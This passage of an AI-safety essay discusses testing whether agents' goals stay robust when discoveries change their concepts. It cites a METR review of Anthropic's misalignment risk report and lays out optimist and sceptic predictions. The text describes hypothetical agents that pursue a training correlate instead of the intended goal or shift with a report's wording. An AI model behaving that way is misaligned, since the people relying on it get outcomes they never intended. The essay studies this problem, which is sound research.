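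In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

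If we are reassured mainly because agents have limited capabilities, that reassurance will weaken as they improve. More capable agents are also more likely to make discoveries that change their ontologies.

One clear failure on a rebinding test would show that an agent's goal isn't robust. Repeated success couldn't guarantee that the agent would pass the next test, but success on a wide range of unfamiliar discoveries would be much better evidence of robustness than a year of reports that the frog count was above 500.

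### What each position predicts

If the optimists are right, an agent with a strong model should get most of the disputed samples right when its scaffold stores the goal together with the reason for it. This should hold for invented minerals as well as familiar ones, and should continue to hold after the scaffold has summarised its record. Removing the reason should lower the score, and restoring it should bring back most of what was lost. If strong models could identify which samples the engineers wanted but kept buying by colour in every reasonable scaffold, that would be evidence against the optimists.

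If the sceptics are right, agents will handle discoveries that resemble ones in their training data, but will do much worse as the new ontology becomes less familiar and requires more connected ideas than their notes can convey. Better scaffolds might delay this decline but shouldn't prevent it. A model that kept learning as it worked should do better, at least if a lack of continual learning causes the decline.

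The sceptics also differ in the mistakes they expect. If Perrier and Bennett are right, a model's decisions would probably change with the wording of the laboratory's report, like agent C's. If Gillen and Barnett are right, the model would probably behave like agent B and consistently pursue something that accompanied the goal in training. High scores on very unfamiliar ontologies, from models whose weights stayed fixed, would be strong evidence against the sceptics as a group.

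Agent A's 94% is compatible with the view that no agent carries a goal unchanged into new concepts, because that view mainly concerns the cases the main score excludes, where people disagree about what the goal should now mean. Researchers should therefore report how many cases they exclude. For example, if the engineers had examined 130 samples and disagreed about 30 that remove lead but make the water taste slightly bitter, the researchers should report those 30. If the view is right, the share of disputed cases should grow as discoveries become more fundamental, and learning more about what the company originally wanted should leave some of them unsettled.

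To test this, researchers could give human buyers the same instruction, records and laboratory report. If the buyers and the engineers agreed on nearly all 130 samples once they knew the facts, the original goal would have settled more of the answer than this position allows. If they still disagreed, choosing one side would hardly count as getting the answer wrong, but the agent should have told the company that there was a choice.
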